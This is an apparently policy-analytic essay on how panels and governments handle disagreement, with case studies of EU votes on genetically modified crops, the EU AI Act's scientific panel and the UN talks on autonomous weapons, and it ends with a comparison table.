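A later experiment suggests that the two methods can work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey asked people how they would divide money between two options, then put them in groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. In some groups, they told one member to act as devil's advocate. Groups with both real disagreement and an assigned advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice.

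Small groups in a laboratory have far less at stake than a ministry or an expert commission, so these results are only suggestive. They support appointing people who really hold the rival views before assigning anyone to object. For cases where no such person is available, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, recommends replacing the usual ten minutes of role play with several days in which someone writes pages on why the decision is wrong and then answers questions about them.

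### What a policy body could borrow

An official panel could not easily copy the whole eight-week project. The UN panel, for instance, had less time than that for its first report. But it could use a short version for the two or three disputes that matter most to a decision:

1. Members from each side write the disputed question together and check each other's summary of their views. They also name who will judge the answer, and try out the wording on awkward cases such as the Hugging Face break-in.
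2. Before the evidence arrives, each member records how likely a yes is, how serious they would think the risk after either answer, and which policy they would then support.
3. The panel sets a date on which it will publish the answer, compare it with the forecasts and let members explain whether they have changed their minds.

The forecasting project did not score changes in policy, which a government would need to know about. One sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity. For that participant, closing the gap between the estimates would not change any decision a minister has to make. Other people may agree about the odds and still want different laws.

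The government could pass a testing law now and commit to reviewing it in 2028 against the panel members' recorded forecasts. Like the project, the panel could use pseudonyms so that members feel free to give honest estimates, but it should also publish each forecaster's field and type of employer.

Better forecasts would not resolve disagreements about values. Someone who puts great weight on future generations may think a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies expensive precautions, while someone with a sick child may think it a poor reason to delay new medicines. A small group of forecasters also cannot represent the public. The organisers of the 2023 project chose its 22 participants for their views on extinction and their ability to argue about it. The project had no group for people who put present harms such as bias first, or for those who see slow development as the greater danger.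 A parliament that uses such forecasts should therefore also hear from people whom AI already affects, and its elected members should decide how much risk to accept and who should bear the consequences.

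## European decisions on genetically modified crops

In the European Union (EU), national governments vote on how much risk to accept from each genetically modified (GM) crop that a company wants to sell. In a proposal to reform the voting rules, the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote that governments had never reached the required majority for or against a GM authorisation. The EU still imports many GM crops, but its farmers grow almost none. This case is a hard test of Stirling's claim that open disagreement need not paralyse decision-makers.

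### One maize from application to authorisation

Corteva, a US seed company, made the maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS-40278-9 by crossing three GM varieties. It survives several weedkillers, including glyphosate, glufosinate and 2,4-D, and may give higher yields. Corteva applied to sell it in the EU, mainly as food and feed, but not to grow it there. Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues evaluated the maize in a scientific opinion, *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS‐40278‐9 (application GMFF‐2022‐6232)* (2025). The European Parliament then opposed it in a resolution, *Genetically modified maize DP202216 x NK603 x DAS-40278-9 and its sub-combinations* (2026).

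1. Corteva applied on 10 March 2023. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risks, declared the application valid on 20 June, and national authorities then had three months to comment.
2. EFSA tries to give its opinion within six months, but extends the limit whenever it asks the company for more information. This opinion took 28 months.
3. EFSA invited public comments for three weeks in early 2025 and received none. Its panel on GM organisms adopted a favourable opinion on 30 October.
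4. On 27 April 2026 the member states voted in a standing committee. Neither side had a large enough majority, a result that the EU calls "no opinion". An appeal committee of the member states voted on 2 June, with the same result.
5. The Commission authorised the maize on 29 June.

The procedure lasted three years and three months, and only nine weeks passed between the first committee vote and the authorisation. On 8 July the European Parliament objected by 417 votes to 167, with 15 abstentions, according to its *Resolution on the Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1443* (2026). It had already passed 98 such objections since 2014. These objections do not bind the Commission, which continues to authorise GM crops.

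Parliament objected partly because EFSA had cleared two pairings of the three traits without experimental data on those pairings from Corteva. The panel inferred that the pairs were safe because it had found no problem with the traits separately or with all three together. That is reasonable unless the third trait suppresses a harmful interaction between the other two. The panel had itself worried about one of these pairs, because one trait lets the maize survive 2,4-D, which imitates a plant growth hormone, and the other may change how the plant responds to that hormone. It found no safety concern after assessing the maize with all three traits.

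The public consultation would have been a good place to raise this specific scientific question, but nobody did, perhaps because three weeks is a short time to read a technical dossier. The consultation on another maize, T25, also brought no comments. The European Commission (2026) pointed this out when it answered Parliament's objection to that crop, and added that EFSA had considered every concern the member states raised. Parliament gets a written reply, but only after the scientists have finished their assessment.

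### Disagreement among scientists

Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, requires EFSA to include any minority opinion when it publishes a panel's opinion, which the panel adopts by a majority of its members. Members of the UN's AI panel have no equivalent right to have their dissent published. The summary of EFSA's maize opinion mentions no dissent and gives no vote count.

Article 30 of the same law covers disagreement between EFSA and other scientific bodies. EFSA must watch for possible conflicts early, contact the other body, share the relevant information and identify the points in dispute. If a substantial scientific disagreement remains and the other body is an EU agency, one of the Commission's scientific committees or a national body, the two must work together either to resolve it or to write a public joint document explaining the contested issues and the uncertainties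 in the data.

The rule in Article 30 is a good one because it requires each body to describe the dispute in terms the other accepts, without forcing either to give way. It resembles the first stage of an adversarial collaboration, but it does not require the two bodies to design a study that could settle the dispute.

The duty to resolve a scientific disagreement or publish a joint account of it did not apply to the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, which the European Parliament raised against the maize. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen, while EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Because the cancer agency belongs to the World Health Organization, Article 30 required EFSA only to contact it and share information. The duty would have applied if the European Chemicals Agency had disagreed with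 EFSA, but the chemicals agency saw no need to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

A joint account would have been useful in the glyphosate case too. The cancer agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EFSA also considers how much of it people are likely to encounter. A government could accept both findings and still need to decide what to do about exposure.

Article 30 helps less with Parliament's complaint about weedkiller residues, because it deals with conflicting scientific opinions and this dispute is about who should study the residues. The GM panel does not assess residues left on a modified plant, because they are outside its remit, but Parliament argued that the modification can change how the plant breaks a weedkiller down.

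### How a vote ends in "no opinion"

A proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of the member states support it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Opponents must meet the same two thresholds to reject it. An abstention counts towards neither side, so it hinders passage as much as a vote against.

The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports the results of two appeal committee votes that show the effect. The EU then had 28 members, so either side needed 16 states.

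| | Soybean MON87769 (2015) | Cotton MON88913 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 11 states, 38.76% of the population | 10 states, 29.57% |
| Against | 13 states, 30.54% | 11 states, 16.64% |
| Abstaining | 4 states, 30.70% | 6 states, 44.56% |
| If all who abstained had voted in favour | 15 states, 69.46%: no opinion | 16 states, 74.13%: approved |
| If all who abstained had voted against | 17 states, 61.24%: no opinion | 17 states, 61.20%: no opinion |

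Six governments could have approved the cotton if they had all voted for it. Neither side could have won the soybean vote, even if every abstaining state had joined it. The supporters would have been one state short, and the opposing states would have had too few people. A simple majority would not have produced an obvious winner either, since more states opposed the soybean but the states in favour had more people.

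After a "no opinion", the Commission can usually adopt its proposal, but its explanation of the procedure lists three exceptions. One covers measures to protect the health of people, animals or plants, so proposals on GM crops go to the appeal committee. If that committee also reaches no opinion, the Commission may then authorise the crop.

A government that abstains can thus let an import go ahead without voting for it. In an explanation of its reform plans that EUbusiness published, the Commission complained that member states were "unable – and often unwilling – to agree among themselves". Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, said in 2016 that forcing the Commission to decide in such cases was "not democracy", as the Commission recalled in its reform proposal.

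"No opinion" also says little about what governments think. Parliament's resolution on the Corteva maize reports the result of both votes but not how many states were on each side. In *Thirty-six objections and counting*, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complains that national experts vote in closed meetings and that their names are secret. Germany's gene technology commission, by contrast, printed the Greens' reasons for opposing its report. If the committee published each state's vote with a paragraph of reasons, the Commission would know whether states objected to EFSA's science, to weedkillers or to GM farming as such.

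### Two proposals to change the count

In 2017 the Commission proposed that the appeal committee should ignore abstentions and apply the two tests only to states that voted for or against. This change would not have produced a decision in any of the eight votes under the present rules that the Commission's 2015 paper lists. In the soybean vote, 24 states would have counted. The 13 against made up 54 per cent of them, just under the threshold, and had only 44 per cent of the 24 states' combined population. The 11 in favour had 56 per cent of that population, well below the 65 per cent they needed. Governments might have voted differently if they could no longer avoid taking a side by abstaining, so the reform could have had more effect than these figures suggest.

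Parliament wanted to change the default outcome instead. In December 2020 it voted for amendments under which the Commission could not authorise a GM crop unless a qualified majority of states supported it. The vote was 429 to 85, with 182 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote, a site that tracks Parliament's votes. In July 2026 Parliament was still urging the Council, where the national governments meet, to adopt its own position on the plan.

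Under Parliament's rule, all 66 votes on GM food and feed in the Commission's list for 2004 to 2015 would have ended in refusal. That includes the closest one, in 2011, when 17 of 27 states supported 1507 maize but fell 4 votes short of the 255 they needed. Under the system used then, each state had a fixed number of votes. Both proposals would mainly change which side wins when governments disagree, rather than bring them to agreement.

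### Imports go ahead and cultivation stalls

Opinion on imports has changed surprisingly little. In December 2003, in the first test of new EU rules on GM products, the standing committee split 6 to 6 with three abstentions over a Syngenta maize, according to The Scientist's *No lifting of Euro GM ban yet*. The governments split the same way in another vote the next year.

| Vote | States for, against and abstaining | Weighted votes or population in favour |
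|---|---|---|
| Bt11 maize, food and feed, 2004 | 6, 6, 3 | 40% |
| H7-1 sugar beet, food and feed, 2007 | 15, 9, 3 | 57% |
| 1507 maize, food and feed, 2011 | 17, 9, 1 | 73% |
| MON87769 soybean, food and feed, 2015 | 11, 13, 4 | 39% |
| Amflora potato, cultivation, 2007 | 10, 11, 6 | 38% |
| 1507 maize, cultivation, 2014 (informal vote) | 5, 19, 4 | 22% |

Until late 2014 a proposal needed between 71 and 74 per cent of the weighted votes, depending on how many states the EU had. In the table, the present rule, 65 per cent of the population, applies only to the soybean. Later votes had similar results. Greens/EFA's *GMOs again fail to secure member state support* reports that 11 states voted for DAS-40278-9, one of the varieties in Corteva's 2026 maize, with 16 against and one abstaining. On 21 October 2025 the appeal committee reached no opinion on five more crops, according to *EU Statements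 at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 24 October 2025* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

The two votes on 1507 maize are the most revealing because they concern the same plant. Seventeen governments voted to let people and animals eat it, but three years later only five voted to let farmers grow it. Growing a crop nearby raises questions that eating an imported one does not, about wild plants, neighbouring organic farms and what the countryside is for.

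For imports, the Commission usually breaks the deadlock in favour of the applicant. In another reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) described a case in which the two committees voted in October and November 2025 and neither reached a qualified majority for or against. It said that the law then required the Commission to decide, and that it adopted the decision on 27 February 2026.

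The Commission could have broken the deadlock over cultivation too, but it has mostly left those applications undecided. It authorised the Amflora potato in 2010, but an EU court annulled that decision in 2013 because of procedural mistakes, according to GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops. The only GM crop that EU farmers still grow is MON810, a maize first authorised in 1998.

The Commission probably stalled because it did not want to impose GM farming on 19 opposed governments. Disagreement alone does not explain the stall, since governments also disagreed about imports and the Commission approved those anyway. Nor does the case fit the usual definition of gridlock, because most of the states voting on 1507 preferred the default outcome, in which nobody grew it. Stirling's claim holds up fairly well in the import cases. In the cultivation cases, the Commission could have made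 a decision despite open disagreement, but it chose to wait.

### The 2015 opt-out

In 2015 the EU tried to let governments disagree about GM crops without blocking one another. Directive 2015/412 allows a member state to ban the growing of a GM crop on its territory for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or economic effects. The state no longer has to show that the European Food Safety Authority misjudged the risks. This makes rival positions easier to see, because a government that dislikes industrial farming can say so instead of presenting its objection as a dispute about toxicology.

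The law might also have unblocked cultivation elsewhere, since states with a ban at home had less reason to vote against cultivation in other countries. But when the appeal committee voted on three types of GM maize for cultivation on 27 March 2017, a clear majority of states still voted against, according to Greens/EFA's *GM maize for cultivation* (2017). They did not have a qualified majority. In GMWatch's *Commission should withdraw its proposals for GMO cultivation*, a Green politician pointed out that many countries had already banned cultivation at home.

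Some governments may have feared that pollen or seed would cross the border, and others probably opposed the crops wherever they grew. The opt-out usefully settled who could ban a crop at home, but it did not persuade opposing governments to let other countries grow new crops, so approvals for cultivation remained stalled.

### A new law for gene-edited plants

The latest reform, proposed by the Commission in 2023, changes which plants need an authorisation. It covers plants bred with new genomic techniques. These are targeted mutagenesis, which alters a plant's existing DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which adds genetic material from plants that could cross with it naturally. Corteva's maize, which contains genes from bacteria, remains under the old rules.

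For more than two years the proposal lacked a qualified majority for a final text. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GM crops, reports that France, Poland and Greece changed their positions and provided one in December 2025. On 21 April 2026 the Council approved the text with 18 of 27 states and 66.59 per cent of the population, according to Inf'OGM. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. (Belgium and Germany had also abstained on Syngenta's maize in 2003.)

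The supporters had only 1.59 percentage points to spare. Greece has a little over 2 per cent of the EU's population, so the proposal would have failed if any one of the three countries that switched to supporting it had switched back. Parliament approved the text on 17 June, and Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that those who wanted to amend or reject it lacked the votes. According to the European Commission, Regulation 2026/1388 has been in force since 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GM rules cover these plants.

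The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones and will be exempt from GM law once a verification procedure confirms their equivalence, as the *Implementation Strategy* for the regulation explains. Other plants made with these techniques are in category 2. States may restrict or ban growing category 2 plants, and organic producers may not use plants from either category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

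This law lets policy proceed despite disagreement. GMWatch's *More reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026) quotes the campaign group Save Our Seeds, which called the vote "a sad day for democracy and science". Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that the farm organisations Copa and Cogeca welcomed a "landmark decision". The governments argued once, at length, about a category of plants, and most of the plants' makers will not need a political vote on each product that qualifies for category 1.

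Removing the authorisation vote for category 1 plants will save a great deal of time if the definition of category 1 is sound. But a government with doubts about a particular category 1 plant will no longer be able to register them in a vote, and the opt-out applies only to category 2. The EU could keep some record of disagreement by publishing governments' objections during verification, with an answer to each, even if the objections could not delay the plant.

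### The AI Act's committee and scientific panel

The EU's AI Act uses the same examination procedure for many of its detailed rules. National representatives vote in an Artificial Intelligence Committee, where a qualified majority must meet the same two tests. If they reach no opinion, the Commission may usually go ahead, although a measure to protect people's health or safety might have to go to an appeal committee first.

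The procedure has worked more smoothly for AI than for crops in at least one case so far. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets up a scientific panel on AI, states that it follows the committee's opinion. The governments therefore agreed on the panel's rules, which is easier than agreeing on a product.

GM crops and AI models also differ in what happens when no decision is made. A GM crop stays off the market until the Commission authorises it, but a company can release a general-purpose AI model without a vote by the member states. If governments are deadlocked over a new rule for such models and the Commission hesitates, as it did over cultivation, the models stay on sale without the rule. That delay would work against people who fear fast AI development, whereas delay over crops mostly harms the companies that want to sell them.

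The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Its 60 experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. One of their main powers is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk.

| Step | Support needed | What the AI Office must do |
|---|---|---|
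| Qualified alert | A simple majority of all members: 31 of 60 | Process it within two weeks, then act or close it |
| Request for information from a model's provider | One third of members: 20 of 60 | Process it within two weeks, and give reasons if it refuses |
| Public hearing with interested parties | Three members can ask the chair, who may agree | Help to organise it, as part of the panel's secretariat |

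The lower threshold for requesting information is sensible because it lets twenty worried experts ask for evidence that might convince the others. However, the request must come from the member in charge of a particular task, and the AI Office can refuse it. The New York task force had no right to request such evidence.

The threshold for an alert is harder to defend, because the regulation does not provide for minority views. Suppose 30 experts think a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon and the other 30 are unconvinced. The panel cannot issue an alert, and the regulation does not require it to tell the AI Office that half its members wanted one. If one of the unconvinced experts changes sides, the AI Office receives an alert but may not learn that 29 members disagreed. At EFSA, by contrast, even a single expert can publish a minority opinion.

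Counting silence as approval could also hide disagreement. The regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting, including by "silence procedure", which treats a text as approved unless members object before a deadline. A busy expert who does not reply counts as a supporter. In the crop committees, by contrast, a government counts as a supporter only if it votes in favour. For a decision as serious as an alert, the panel should ask every member for an explicit yes or no.

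The AI Office does not have to give the panel reasons when it closes an alert, though it must when it refuses a request for information. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not clearly require it to publish alerts. A majority of the panel could therefore warn about a model and receive no explanation, and the public might never learn of the warning.

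Most of this would be easy to improve. The panel adopts its own rules of procedure by simple majority and must review them at least every two years. It could require every opinion and alert to state the vote count and include signed minority views. It could also forward any proposed alert that at least 20 members support, marked as a minority warning, so that the AI Office would know about it without having to treat it as the panel's decision. But the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to change its rules, and the AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The AI Office therefore has a say in whether minority views are reported, although it would have to answer them.

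## Talks on autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal, unlike EU votes on GM crops, where a qualified majority can outvote the rest. The convention's members have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2014. By September 2026 a majority wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but in November they agreed only to keep working on a text for two more years.

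Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons need not use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

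### One objection is enough

The convention dates from 1980 and works through separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

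International humanitarian law (the law of war) still applies if the countries agree on nothing. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Under the consensus rule, a government that thinks those rules are enough can block new ones by objecting, without having to persuade anyone.

In 2016, after three rounds of informal meetings, the countries set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave it the task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations report (2025). An instrument could be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments could work on the contents while still disagreeing about its legal status. The group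 had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and had to finish before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could contribute, but only governments could block the text.

### A treaty, guidelines or existing law

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria, Panama and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the automated transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria feared that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland also wants a treaty but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Supporters of a treaty generally propose banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the rest. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons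 that target people, because it doubts that they could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

Russia and Israel think existing law is sufficient. Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

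Other governments accept common guidance without committing to a treaty. Turkey wants any document to record areas of agreement and not to become a step towards binding rules. India wants more time for discussion, including on how states apply principles they have already accepted, and warns against stigmatising new technology. The United States favours more detailed work on how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing how they meet their legal obligations. France would be happy to negotiate an instrument but has offered to support any mandate that could win consensus.

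This dispute is partly about facts. Russia expects the weapons to spare civilians, while the ICRC expects their effects to be hard to predict and limit. Engineers from both sides could test specific systems together, as in an adversarial collaboration, although armies would be reluctant to share the results.

### From eleven principles to a draft instrument

In 2019 the countries adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. They confirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles did not settle what human control should involve.

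The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a much more detailed "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit using a weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also says that states should ensure they can deactivate a weapon in good time or that it can disable itself. The text opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a paragraph in December and reject it the following September.

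| Version | Wording on human control | Requirements for predictability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 rolling text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Absent |
| July 2026 draft report | "Human judgement and control" | Present |
| September 2026 final report | "Control and human judgment" | Absent |

The text kept changing, as the last column shows. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that the December version had lost language they had already agreed on predictability, traceability and reliability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the July draft included those requirements and added explainability. The final report dropped all four requirements.

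The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on targets. The December text had restricted the weapons to "military objects", but the July draft did not. The ICRC asked for a stricter limit that would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon detects it.

### Two words in a different order

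Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on. In the December text, the only brackets enclose a phrase that would limit the definition of an autonomous weapon to the purposes of the convention. A reader can see which words are in dispute but not who objected or why. The paragraph on human control had no brackets, yet governments argued about it at length in September.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automated transcript of one drafting session, records a dispute over word order. The chair had proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order might suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "human" would then describe only the judgment, so a reader might think that a machine could control itself.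 The UK preferred the new order because human supervision is only one of the controls an armed force uses.

The governments also disagreed about when a person has to make a judgement. Suppose a commander switches on an air-defence system in the morning, having decided that its use will be lawful, and civilian aircraft enter the area at noon. The proposed wordings would treat this case differently:

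- **The chair's text** allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects that the use would be lawful. Norway feared that the commander's decision in the morning would be enough.
- **Norway's text**, which built on one from Ireland, required people to be able to act on their judgement, including when changing circumstances called for a new one. The commander would need some way to restrict or stop the system at noon.
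- **Israel's text** required only that the use comply with humanitarian law. Safeguards that the armed forces had set up beforehand could be enough, without a person judging each use.

Singapore argued that the Irish wording was impractical for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving no time to intervene. Norway replied that people would only have to be able to apply their judgement whenever the law required it, not keep constant control. This seems a good answer for the aircraft at noon but is less convincing when a missile is seconds away.

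The transcript records these arguments in full, but the compromise wording hides some of them. The ICRC wanted the measures for exercising control, such as limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, to be minimum requirements, while Israel saw them as optional tools. The chair introduced the list of measures with a sentence that made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Each side could accept the sentence and later claim that it supported its own reading. Putting two alternative verbs in brackets would have been less elegant, but it would have shown readers the disagreement.

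The chair could record more in his own name because he did not need every government to approve his words. His rolling text began as a synthesis of rival proposals. On 4 September, the last day, he also read out the understandings behind the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations' automated transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

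Turkey then joined the consensus and explained its reservations. It said that the language on control created no new legal standard and that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. The chair agreed to put the statement in the meeting record and on the convention's website. The statement is close to a minority report, but it is in a separate document, whereas German commissions print minority reports with the main text.

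### What the objections cost

The chair stopped the clock that Friday evening so the group could finish its report, which governments adopted early on Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations, as well as the four requirements on predictability and related qualities.

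Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but governments gave similar accounts at the preparatory meeting. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work. Panama and Switzerland also regretted the omissions. None of them identified the state behind each deletion. The chair was more positive, saying that every delegation had made difficult concessions and that the result took the group further than ever before.

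Human Rights Watch complains that the final text refers only to humanitarian law and no longer to international law in general. This loss may be smaller than it looks, because the chair described the requirement for human control as a way to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had thought that a US proposal with this wording amounted to much the same as its own preferred text, because the wording would include human rights law where that applies in war.

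Deleting the predictability requirement is more serious. The ICRC had said that the requirement helped implement the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A general ban is harder to apply if the text does not also require developers to make a weapon predictable. A reader has to compare the final report with the July draft to find this change.

Objections about procedure also took up time. The convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. At the review conference the following year, some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules, diplomats told the Greek news site InfoCom (*ΟΗΕ*, 2026). The procedural disputes affected more than the talks on autonomous weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted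 that they had prevented the conference from reviewing how countries apply the existing convention.

### The November 2026 review conference

By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the convention's 128 members (55 per cent) as supporting negotiations. Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The conference reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session.

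*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report republished by WFTV, says that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

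The new mandate is a small advance on the old one. The group previously had to list the elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal status. It now has to write the instrument and can address that status openly. But Bot Mutiny quotes the mandate as asking countries "to elaborate by consensus", so any government that opposes a treaty can object again in 2028.

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC thought the conference had missed an opportunity. According to InfoCom, a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. The stalled negotiations fit the usual definition of gridlock better than GM cultivation did, because most members preferred an available alternative and could not adopt it.

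### Majority votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can also vote on autonomous weapons, and no country has a veto there. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 156 states supported a resolution on the subject in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025. A year later the number was 163, or 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

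These votes cannot bind the convention's members. The UN General Assembly called on them in resolution 80/57 to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call from 163 states to negotiate such an instrument.

The vote totals probably overstate how many governments are ready to negotiate now. In September 2025, only 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). That autumn, 156 states supported the General Assembly resolution, but it mentioned future negotiations without setting a date, so voting for it committed a government to little.

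The votes still show how isolated the objectors are, which a consensus decision hides. When the convention fails to agree on a treaty, the result is the same whether one country objected or sixty did. A lopsided count may make it harder for the objectors' allies to describe the issue as evenly divided.

### Taking the talks elsewhere

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments have done twice. In 1996 the convention's members agreed on tighter rules for landmines but did not ban them. Canada then helped organise separate talks, which led to a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, and governments agreed on a ban in 2008. In both cases, the final negotiating conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote.

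The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and if the talks move, the countries best able to build autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a ban. India and Japan value the existing convention because it includes the major military powers. Even South Africa, which wants a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that it opposed moving the talks because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

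Later events strengthen this objection. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. Autonomous weapons may be even harder to control by treaty, because inspectors can recognise a landmine, but a software update might let an ordinary drone choose its own targets.

Keeping the talks within the convention does not bind the major powers either if they accept only voluntary guidelines. A treaty among willing states would at least restrict its members, and it might also make the weapons less acceptable in other countries. India's concern about stigmatising the technology suggests that some governments expect international disapproval to matter.

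Supporters could also act inside the convention. Panama suggested exploring Article 8, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 that support negotiations would be enough to call the conference, but adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus.

InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters could announce now that they will begin one if the group has not produced a binding text by the end of its two-year mandate. This would preserve the chance of an agreement with the major powers while making delay less attractive to them. If the talks moved outside the convention, the July 2026 draft would be a better starting point than the final report, because it contains the requirements that governments later removed to reach consensus.

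## When disagreement stops a decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and the EU has left most applications to grow GM crops undecided. In the other cases, officials mostly went ahead despite open objections. The five questions from the Lords inquiry help explain the difference.

| Case | Who may dissent? | Where do readers find the dissent? | Must anyone answer it? | Who decides? | Does the decision wait? |
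|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Members of the advisory panel, but not the writers | A footnote or appendix | No | Governments | No |
| UN panel on AI | No member has a formal right | Press coverage, if anywhere | No | Governments | No |
| German commissions | Every member | In the report itself | No, though the AI commission printed six replies | The Bundestag | Rarely; MPs planned their Kalkar vote for after the inquiry |
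| New York task force | No right within the report | Testimony, the press and a shadow report | No | The mayor and council | No |
| NRC | Staff and contractors | A case file, if managers release it | Yes, with reasons | Senior managers | Not normally |
| US climate review | Five chosen challengers; eight reviewers could comment | The challengers' report; the reviewers' comments came out through a lawsuit | In practice, "Comments noted" was enough | The EPA | No |
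| GM crops in the EU | EFSA's experts and national governments | Experts' dissents appear with EFSA's opinion; governments vote in closed meetings | Parliament gets a written reply | Governments, or the Commission if they deadlock | Briefly for imports, for years for cultivation |
| Autonomous weapons | Every member country | Meeting records and separate statements | No | All the countries, by consensus | Yes |

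The table omits the forecasting project and the workshop between the two AI camps, because no official decision depended on them.

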